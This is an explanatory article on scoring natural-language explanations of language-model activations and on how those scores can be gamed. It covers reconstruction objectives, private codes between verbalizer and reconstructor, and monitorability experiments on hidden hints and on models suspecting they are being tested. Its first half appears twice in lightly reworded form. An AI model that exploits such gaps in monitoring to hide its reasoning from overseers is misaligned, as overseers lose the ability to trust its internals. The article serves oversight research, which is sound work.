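# How natural-language explanations of model activations are scored, and how the scores can be gamed

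## What is being scored, and what it means to game a score

An activation explanation is a short text in ordinary language meant to describe what a language model represents at some point in its processing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, turn text into numbers and pass them through a few dozen layers to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). At each layer, the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, it has 3,584 numbers, which a person can't interpret just by reading them. Later layers compute from this activation and those at earlier positions, so these vectors must contain whatever the model has worked out by that stage and still needs.

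Several methods now use one language model to explain the activations of another, the target model, in words. These explanations are hard to check because nobody can read an activation vector directly and compare. Researchers therefore use indirect scores, and an explanation can score highly for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### The explanations and where they came from

The older tool for looking inside a model was the probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations. A probe can detect only the property that someone built it to detect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the peak of work on probes between 2016 and 2019.

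In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the fixed list of questions and described individual neurons instead. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes on the way to its output, and it is high on some inputs and near zero on most. For every one of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, they collected the passages on which the neuron ran highest and had GPT-4 write a short description based on them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the work that followed. It gives the example description "Personal experiences or opinions", which is based on passages about childhood memories, a rewarding career and an appreciation for science.

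Neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. The usual account is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this training requires the features to mean anything to a person. Researchers then label the features by much the same procedure as for neurons. By mid-2024 they were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

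One-line descriptions of this sort cover a component across many texts, and the model that writes them works from passages, without ever receiving the vector. A verbalizer does receive it: it is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a language model's own processing of a prompt and let it continue, with no extra training. LatentQA, from the same year, trained a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened that training and gave the result its current name. An activation oracle receives a prompt with one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own vector h at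 the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then generates an answer as any language model would. It is trained on tasks with known answers: answering questions about a system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation), giving yes-or-no classifications of texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activation.

In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a way to explain activations without asking a question about them. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, pairs a verbalizer, which writes four or five short snippets about one activation, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the snippets alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. The lack of a question affects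 how much an answer is worth, because an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the wording, while an NLA has no such cue. Chalnev independently reached nearly the same design, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something like it in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens. In November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended the design to draw on several layers and positions at once.

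### Three things "correct" can mean

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "In November 1519 the Joseon court arrested a group of reformers in a single night." Joseon was the dynasty that ruled Korea at the time. A verbalizer takes the activation at the last word and writes, "Korean dynastic history; the text mentions King Jungjong." Jungjong was king in 1519, but the sentence does not name him. This example is invented, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the same type of error in NLA explanations, which respond to text about a dynasty by naming a particular king who does not appear in it.

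The claim about Jungjong is false as a description of the input text, and anyone who reads the text can see this. The usual word for a specific claim with no support in the source is confabulation.

Whether the activation encodes Jungjong is a separate question. A model that has learned a good deal of Korean history may well form some representation of the king when it processes "Joseon" next to "1519". The explanation would then be wrong about the text but right about something in the vector. Conversely, "November" is in the sentence, but the vector at the last word may hold no trace of the month, in which case an explanation that mentions November would be true of the text but not of the activation.

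Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a strict version of this second sense, in which an activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced exactly that vector. In practice, researchers often use a weaker standard, which requires only that a probe can recover the information. A verbalizer may still omit information that meets either standard. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can correctly put into words, so an explanation that leaves Jungjong out is poor evidence that he is absent from the activation.

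Even if a vector holds some information, the model may not use it. Suppose the vector does hold Jungjong, and the model continues the passage with "on charges of factionalism". The information about the king may have had no effect on those words. Probing researchers learned to distinguish use from encoding, because a model's behaviour need not depend on information that someone can decode from it. *Before the Choice* (2026) and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) both build on this distinction. Finding out whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, a technique from 2021, deletes the information a probe relies on and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

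Šekrst and Geld's standard example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed a "Texas" feature inside the model and replaced it with a "California" feature, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The equivalent test for the Joseon sentence would be to replace Jungjong with another king inside the model and see whether the continuation changes. Šekrst and Geld concede that even the Dallas test is imperfect, because the features belong to a more readable stand-in for the model, although the changed answer comes from the model itself.

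A model can also use information that a given activation doesn't contain. The date might be missing from the vector at the last word and still affect what comes next, because later layers can retrieve it from the position of "1519". Even a perfect explanation of one activation would therefore only partly explain why the model wrote what it wrote.

The wording of an explanation seldom makes clear which of these senses is meant. "The text mentions King Jungjong" is grammatically a claim about the text, but the person running the verbalizer wants a report on the vector. The word "faithful", common in this literature, is ambiguous in the same way. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applies it to individual claims that are true of the activation and that the reconstruction depends on, and explicitly excludes what the model goes on to compute. Šekrst and Geld use it only for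 explanations that correctly identify the role a state plays in producing the output, so an explanation could easily meet Dingeto's definition but not theirs.

### Why there is no answer key

A claim about the input can be checked against the input itself, but there is usually nothing to check a claim about the activation against. People design the training procedure, and that procedure sets the model's weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." No document records what a given direction in a given layer stands for.

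Denamganaï connects the difficulty to eliciting latent knowledge, the known AI alignment problem of finding out what a model knows when no outsider can check the answer. On this view, any experiment that labels an explanation of an activation true or false must either solve that problem or assume it away. I think nearly all of them assume it away, which need not be a fault as long as the assumption is explicit.

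## What is being scored, and what it means to game a score

An activation explanation is a short text in ordinary language meant to describe what a language model represents at some point in its processing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, turn text into numbers, pass them through a few dozen layers and predict the next word. At each layer, the model holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token (a word or a fragment of one). This vector is called the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, it contains 3,584 numbers. Later layers compute from this vector and from the activations at earlier positions, so any earlier result they use must be encoded in these vectors, but a person can't read it by looking at the numbers.

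Several methods now use a second language model to describe a target model's activations in words. These descriptions are hard to check because nobody can read an activation vector and compare the description with it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect scores, and a description can score well for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

### The explanations and where they came from

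The older tool for looking inside a model was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations. A probe can detect only the property it was trained to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the fixed list of questions with descriptions written by GPT-4. They described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 of them. A neuron is one of the numbers a layer computes on the way to its output, and it is high on some inputs and low on others. For each neuron, they collected passages on which it was highest, showed them to GPT-4 and had it write a short description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the work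 that followed. Its sample description, "Personal experiences or opinions", is based on passages about childhood memories, a rewarding career and an appreciation for science.

Neurons are hard to label because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. The usual account is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this mixing. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this training doesn't require the features to mean anything to a person. Features are labeled afterwards, by much the same procedure as neurons. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features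 from models with billions of parameters.

One-line descriptions of this sort cover a component across many texts, and the model that writes them works from passages, without ever receiving the vector. A verbalizer does receive it: it is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a language model's processing of a prompt and let it continue, with no extra training. LatentQA, from the same year, trained a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened that training and gave the result its current name. An activation oracle receives a prompt with one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the target's activation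 v to the oracle's own vector h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle then generates an answer as any language model would. It is trained on tasks with known answers: answering questions about a system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation), classifying texts with a yes or no, and predicting the words just before or after the activation.

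*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that explains an activation without being given a question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, pairs a verbalizer, which writes four or five short snippets about one activation, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the snippets alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. Chalnev independently reached a closely related design, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, called Consistency Lens. The lack of a question affects how far an NLA's explanations can be trusted, because an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess from the wording, while an NLA has no such cue. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*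 (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) extended the design to draw on several layers and positions at once.

### Three things "correct" can mean

Suppose a target model processes the sentence "In November 1519 the Joseon court arrested a group of reformers in a single night." Joseon was the dynasty that ruled Korea at the time. A verbalizer takes the activation at the last word and writes, "Korean dynastic history; the text mentions King Jungjong." Jungjong was king in 1519, but the sentence does not name him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLA explanations that make this type of error, naming a particular king who does not appear in a text about a dynasty.

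The claim about Jungjong is false as a description of the input text, as anyone can see by reading the sentence. A specific claim that the source doesn't support is usually called a confabulation.

Whether the activation encodes Jungjong is a separate question. A model trained on enough Korean history may well form some representation of the king when it processes "Joseon" next to "1519". The explanation would then be wrong about the text but still identify something the activation encodes. Conversely, the sentence contains "November", but the activation at the last word may not encode the month. In that case, an explanation that mentions November would be true of the text but not of the activation.

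*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses a strict definition, under which an activation settles a claim if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced exactly that vector. In practice, researchers often use a weaker standard, that a probe can recover the information. Neither standard guarantees that a verbalizer will mention the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can express in the intended words, so an explanation that omits Jungjong is poor evidence that he is absent from the activation.

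Even if someone can decode information from a model, the model's behaviour may not depend on it. Suppose the vector does encode Jungjong, and the model continues the passage with "on charges of factionalism". The model may not have used the information about the king to produce those words. Probing researchers came to distinguish encoding from use, and both *Before the Choice* (2026) and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) build on that distinction. Testing for use requires an intervention such as amnesic probing (2021), which deletes the information a probe relies on and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

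Šekrst and Geld's standard illustration is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed a "Texas" feature inside the model and put a "California" feature in its place, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The equivalent test for the Joseon sentence would be to replace Jungjong with another king and see how the model continues. Šekrst and Geld concede that even the Dallas test has a weakness, because the features belong to a more readable stand-in for the model, although the changed answer comes from the model itself.

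The model can also use information that a given activation doesn't contain. The vector at the last word might not contain the date, but the date can still affect what the model writes next, because later layers can retrieve it from the position of "1519". A perfect explanation of one activation would therefore only partly explain why the model wrote what it did.

The wording of an explanation seldom makes clear which kind of correctness is intended. "The text mentions King Jungjong" is worded as a claim about the text, but the person running the verbalizer wants a report on the vector. The word "faithful", common in this literature, is also ambiguous. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls an individual claim faithful if it is true of the activation and the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly excludes what the model goes on to compute. Šekrst and Geld call an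 explanation faithful only if it assigns a state the role it actually plays in producing the output. An explanation could easily meet Dingeto's definition but not theirs.

### Why there is no answer key

A claim about the input can be checked against the input, but there is usually no reference for checking a claim about the activation. People design the training procedure, and that procedure sets the model's weights. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." So no document records what a given direction in a given layer stands for.

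Denamganaï connects the difficulty to eliciting latent knowledge, the AI alignment problem of finding out what a model knows when no outsider can check the answer. On this view, any experiment that labels an explanation of an activation true or false must either solve that problem or assume that it doesn't arise. Experiments often do the latter by testing only claims that can be checked against the input text. Probes don't solve the problem either, because they also need labelled examples, and the labels come from the text or from the experimenter's idea of what the model must be representing.

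Even full knowledge of the vector would not single out one correct description. "Korean history", "a political purge" and "formal chronicle prose" could all be true of the same activation, as could every paraphrase of each. Feldhus and Kopf would like a benchmark of model components with agreed "gold" descriptions. This looks feasible for a single neuron or feature, but much less so for the questions auditors want these tools to answer. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want to know whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, a belief they call unobservable.

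Without an answer key to check explanations against, researchers use four kinds of score instead. Reconstruction scores measure how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Held-out prediction scores measure how well someone with the explanation can predict something the explainer never saw, such as where a neuron will be active in new text or how the model will answer a changed prompt. Tests with planted answers measure how often explanations reveal a known fact that researchers put into the prompt or trained into the model. Ratings are judgments by people or other language models of whether an explanation is accurate, clear or useful.

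### Four ways to score well without being right

Gaming a score means raising it without making the explanation a more accurate description of the activation. This can happen without anyone intending it. Training that rewards a score will favour whatever raises it, and a method trained without that reward can still score higher than its explanations deserve if the test is too lenient.

One way to game a score is to copy or infer the input. An activation usually carries much of the text that produced it, and a verbalizer that recovers this text, which is called text inversion, can answer many questions from the text alone. In an example from the blog post *current activation oracles are hard to use*, the words just before the activation mention modular arithmetic, and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The report could come from the model's state or from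 the neighbouring words, which oracles spend much of their training predicting. The difference matters a lot for an interpretability tool, because its user already has the input.

The user wants privileged information, which *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines as information accessible by inspecting a model's internal states and not by prompting it from outside. *Before the Choice* notes that a model's activations follow from its weights and its input, so they hold no new knowledge in the information-theoretic sense. The user wants to know which parts of the input the model has kept, how it has organised them and what it has added from its own learning.

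A verbalizer is a language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge. Given a vector that yields only "Joseon" and "1519", it can supply Jungjong from what it knows of Korean history, whether or not the target model ever represented him. Li and colleagues use the example of a person called Alice. When asked for her country of origin, the verbalizer may read it from the target's activations or may already know it. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, so the two know mostly the same things and the answer is right either way. The problem is therefore visible only where their knowledge differs.

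Vagueness works differently, because a vague explanation may be true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï observes that a test that rewards any true account will reward one that conveys no information. He proposes measuring the informativeness of an account c as −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of activations for which c is true. "The model is processing text" has μ = 1 and informativeness zero, while an account true of one activation in a thousand has informativeness of about 6.9, using natural logarithms. Few real explanations are as vague as "the model is processing text", but "a historical narrative with political elements" would pass almost any check against the Joseon sentence, and against thousands of others. The workshop paper *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* treats such unfalsifiable answers as a problem alongside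 text inversion and answering from the oracle's own weights.

The remaining way to game a score involves a verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together. They can develop a private code, wording that is false as English but that the reconstructor relies on. If the pair came to use "Jungjong" for any sixteenth-century court record, the reconstructor would recover the right vector and the score would rise, but a human reader would be misled.

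These methods don't work equally well on every score. A private code raises a score only if the scorer has learned the code, so it is mainly a problem for reconstruction; an outside rater would just see a false statement. Vagueness can raise the score from a lenient rater but does little for reconstruction, because the reconstructor can't identify the right activation from a text that fits thousands of them. Copied text and borrowed knowledge are harder to prevent because they supply real detail, which helps with nearly every kind of score.

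## Reconstruction scores and what they reward in principle

An NLA is trained to increase its reconstruction score, so what a high score can show depends on how the training works. The training recipe below comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and later work on NLAs mostly follows it.

### Training an NLA

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer is a full copy. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted at one position in place of a word's usual vector. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a small learned map converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

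A plain copy of the language model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because the model has never had one of its mid-layer activations as an input. Training therefore starts with worked examples. The researchers cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of the text so far. The verbalizer learned to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the analysis.

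The prompt for these analyses instructed Claude to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. One likely bias is toward detail, because Claude could read the whole passage while the verbalizer receives a single vector. In their published example, Claude's analysis of a passage about the Joseon court gives the date of the arrests and quotes section headings. A verbalizer that learns to imitate such analyses will learn to write dates and quotations, even when it can't recover the right ones from the vector.

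The second stage needs no analyses. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate explanations, and the reconstructor turns each explanation z into a guess ĥ(z). The loss is the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ(z) closer to h. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the error can't be backpropagated through its choice of words. Its reward is −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², and explanations that score higher than the others in their group become more likely. A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the kind of text it wrote after the first stage.

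The software scales every activation to length 1 before comparing it with the guess. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the reward is then 0 for a perfect guess, −2 for one at right angles to the activation and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / V

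Here V is the variance, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If V is 0.8 and L is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The same error would give an FVE of only 0.4 if V were 0.4, so two NLAs with equal FVEs on different layers or models may have different errors. An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true, because the FVE is calculated by comparing vectors, without checking the text's claims.

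In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage. During the second stage it grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, ending between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

Two months before that paper, Chalnev's *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (March 2026) described the independent version of the design, trained on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Chalnev first trained the verbalizer on LatentQA questions and on predicting nearby words, without any written analyses. The second stage was much the same, with a reward for similarity between the original and rebuilt vectors and a penalty to keep the text coherent. The average cosine similarity reached about 0.8, which for vectors of length 1 is a squared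 error of 0.4.

### The case for the score

The main advantage of reconstruction is that it needs no labels, whereas an activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers and has to generalise beyond them. The reconstruction score requires only the activation, which is always available, so it can be computed for any token of any text. It can also reward an explanation for including information nobody thought to ask about.

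It also seems hard to score well with text that says nothing about the activation. A reconstructor that ignores the explanation can do no better than a constant guess, which gives an FVE of 0 at best. A higher score requires the explanation to carry information about the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extend this reasoning to individual claims, which in theory should contribute little if they don't reflect the activation. They also suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly where the target model would lie, because the verbalizer is rewarded for encoding the activation as fully as possible.

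*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. For vectors of length 1, the reward equals, up to scale and a constant, the log-probability of the activation under a bell-shaped distribution centred on the reconstructor's guess. A 2003 result by David Barber and Felix Agakov implies that the average of this log-probability gives a lower bound on the information that the explanations carry about the activations. A high average score therefore shows that the text carries information, but a person who reads the text in the ordinary way may not receive the same information.

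### What the loss leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in their objective requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Readability comes from the worked examples and the penalty. In their early experiments, some runs without the supervised start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

The penalty does much less to make explanations true. It penalizes text that the verbalizer would have been unlikely to write after the first stage, and a fluent sentence with a wrong name in it is not necessarily unlikely. Dingeto notes that the objective does not distinguish between claims that lead to the same reconstruction. If a reconstructor produces the same activation for every Joseon king, an explanation scores the same whether it names Jungjong or Sejong, who reigned a century earlier.

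This is compatible with the argument that empty text can't help, because that argument concerns the explanation as a whole. "Sixteenth-century Korean court record" may supply all the information needed for reconstruction, while a false name in the next clause doesn't lower the score. A false name can even raise the score. "Jungjong" suggests Korea, a royal court and roughly the right century, so it may bring the reconstruction closer to the activation even if the target model never represented that king.

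An explanation can also achieve a low loss by copying the input. The reconstructor consists of the target's own early layers, so it will compute something close to the original activation if given the original passage. Bazzani and Mossing list verbatim repetition of the context among the degenerate solutions to the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that full copying is impossible in their setup, because explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. They still see explanations that quote whole sentences. The length limit is only a partial defence, because copying the last few hundred tokens may be enough to reconstruct many activations quite well.

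A length limit also means that including one detail can require leaving out another. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities during training. Early on, explanations became more likely to mention a plausible technique behind a maths answer or give clues to when a book was written. They later became less likely to do so, while the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that helped the reconstructor more may have replaced details useful to an auditor. For the same reason, training gives a verbalizer little reward for mentioning information from other layers or positions unless it helps to rebuild the particular vector being explained.

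### Information that doesn't move the average

Lek and colleagues show that part of this problem would remain even with a perfect reconstructor, so imperfect training can't be the only cause.

An explanation z rarely fits just one activation. Let H be an activation drawn at random from those that could have produced z, and let μ(z) be their average. The reconstructor has to answer with a single vector u of length 1. Because H and u both have length 1,

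‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 u·H

Averaging over the activations that fit z gives 2 − 2 u·μ(z). This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ(z), so the best achievable error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

An explanation can improve the best achievable score only by changing the average of the possible activations. If it rules out many activations but leaves the average the same, that score doesn't change.

Their example shows that two explanations can carry the same amount of information while only one improves the score. It uses four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. With no explanation, the average is zero, so the best error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" carries exactly one bit because it eliminates up and down, but right and left still cancel out, so the best error is still 2. The explanation "right or up" also carries exactly one bit, but the average of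 the two remaining candidates is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the best error drops to about 0.59.

Flow-NLA, the method Lek and colleagues propose instead, gives the reconstructor a second input, which is a noisy copy of the activation:

x = aH + bε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, which the reconstructor has to separate from the activation with the help of the explanation. Suppose the true activation points right, to (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, lands at (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to "up" as to "right". At the noise level used in the paper's illustration, the best estimate without an explanation is about (0.48, 0.41), a compromise between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up" and moves the best estimate to about (0.91, 0). This explanation earned nothing before, but now it earns a reward because it reduces the squared error from roughly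 0.44 to 0.01.

The full reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, where λ = log(a²/b²)

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost pure signal). With this weighting, R is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the explanation, apart from a term that is the same for every explanation. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises R by about log 2, or 0.69, the one bit of information it supplies. Most of the useful information about an explanation comes from the middle of the range, because at pure noise the task is the original one, where only the average matters, and with hardly any noise the reconstructor can recover the activation without the explanation.

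The derivation is sound, and it doesn't depend on the guess having length 1. If u can have any length, the best error is 1 − ‖μ(z)‖², which also depends only on the average. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and an explanation that narrows the possibilities will usually shift their average at least a little. The score therefore probably under-rewards some kinds of information, as in the contrast between "horizontal" and "right or up", but seldom ignores them completely.

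Flow-NLA also rewards information, which is not the same as truth. Lek and colleagues say that their objective may still favour unsupported wording. In their experiments, unsupported claims increased less under Flow-NLA than under ordinary training, but this doesn't follow from the derivation.

### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld raise a philosophical objection that would apply even if an explanation carried all the information in the vector. They separate the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that characterises it by saying what it does. In their example, an explanation says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If so, deleting the second clause does not change the score. Replacing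 it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the rebuilt vector.

They compare this to a police lineup, where a description of someone's shirt may be enough to single out the right person even if the witness has no idea what that person did that night. In their terms, reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to find the state, which doesn't show that the description is faithful.

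Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the target model's behaviour by editing "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation and steering with the difference. This could be read as evidence that the characterising words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but argue that the new word selected a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what the state does by watching the model's output, which the reconstruction score does not use.

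The argument is valid as a claim about what the score guarantees, because the score is computed from one stored vector and doesn't depend on what the model later does with it. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the example assumes a limiting case in which the second clause doesn't change the reconstruction. Real wording nearly always changes it somewhat, and "softening bad news" may well move it closer to the right activation than "social class" does, because apologies and bad news occur together in text. A true account of a state's role could therefore score better on average than a false one, but this advantage would come from association and would fail when the plausible account is the wrong one.

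Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. This pattern is weaker evidence for Šekrst and Geld's view that the score tracks closeness and not truth, because it fits either reading. They reason that a measure of truth would penalize all false claims equally, but a sensible measure of accuracy would penalize a near miss less than a wild error. For example, naming the wrong Joseon king is a smaller mistake than calling the passage a recipe.

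Šekrst and Geld's practical objection is harder to answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, as they did in their own case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed", because researchers can confirm a hypothesis about rhyme or arithmetic but have no independent record of a production model's hidden aims. The two propose that NLAs report identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, and mark the characterising ones as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervening on the model. They also propose publishing the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate on uncheckable ones.

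### Any language the pair can use

Denamganaï reaches a more general conclusion by drawing on emergent communication, the study of how agents develop a shared language when they have to cooperate. The basic experiment is a referential game, in which a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener acts on the message. The philosopher David Lewis, who devised the original version, held that a signal means nothing beyond the convention the players settle into. NLA training is a referential game in which the listener must rebuild the object. A person using an NLA for oversight is playing a different game, because they must decide which of several possible accounts of the model is true, and training never compares accounts.

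The central proof takes only a line. Let σ be any rule that swaps texts for other texts without ever merging two of them, for instance by exchanging "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor first applies the reverse, σ⁻¹. The two operations cancel:

(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbalizer) = reconstructor ∘ verbalizer

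The swap doesn't change the rebuilt activations, so it doesn't change any score that depends only on them. But a human reader now sees "penalised" where the explanation used to have "rewarded". So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an outsider will read the explanations correctly. The same trick works on Flow-NLA, because its reconstructor could also undo the swap before removing the noise.

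The proof is correct, but it concerns only the score. Training starts from English and penalises departures from it, so a pair is much more likely to end up with some relabellings than with others. Gibberish would incur a large penalty, but swapping two equally common names would incur almost no penalty, and a reader would be least likely to notice that kind of change. Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and legibility may still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces.

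Denamganaï therefore ran experiments on the publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true accounts of each of about 95 real conversations. It then edited each account into up to eight rivals by changing one or two claims, for example by turning a "reality-shifting" adventure into a "time-traveling" one. Monitors tried to rank the true account above its rivals using only the NLA's explanation, the activation or the transcript. Because edited accounts can be recognizable from their wording alone, each monitor also took the test with evidence from the wrong conversation, which set a floor. A monitor's gain is its improvement over that floor divided by the largest improvement possible. For example, a language-model judge reading Qwen's explanations ranked the true account above 61.5% of rivals, against a floor of 56.3%, for a gain of (0.615 − 0.563)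 / (1 − 0.563), or 12%.

The same judge did far better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations, with a gain of 73%. Qwen's explanations thus helped the judge tell which conversation an activation came from, but helped little in telling which account of that conversation was right. Chalnev's results fit this pattern. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but one described a problem about Alice's apples as a story about Sarah's marbles.

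Denamganaï repeated the harder test with the true account paraphrased, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising its wording. The gains for Qwen were:

| Monitor | Evidence | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | NLA explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA's own reconstructor | NLA explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
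| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The 2.0% and 4.9% are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The judge gained about 25% with Gemma's explanations, roughly twice as much as with Qwen's but still far less than was possible with the transcript.

A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain these failures. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did about as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's explanations showed some sign of a shared convention, since Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from them than Qwen's did, but only with the original wording. Denamganaï favors the explanation that training never rewards the verbalizer for excluding a false account, but this is still a conjecture. The probe also did badly, so a single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold many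 of these details in an accessible form.

A second experiment partly closes that gap. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and a separate run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. This can't be determined from the transcript alone, because the model writes the same letter whether it followed the hint or already agreed with it. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, so the information was there. The NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them gained at most 8%. An NLA can leave out the hint and still get a good reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues put the FVE of the released NLAs at 0.75 to 0.80, which leaves at least a fifth of the variance unexplained, and the trace of a hint may be so small a part of the vector that the reward gives little incentive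 to mention it.

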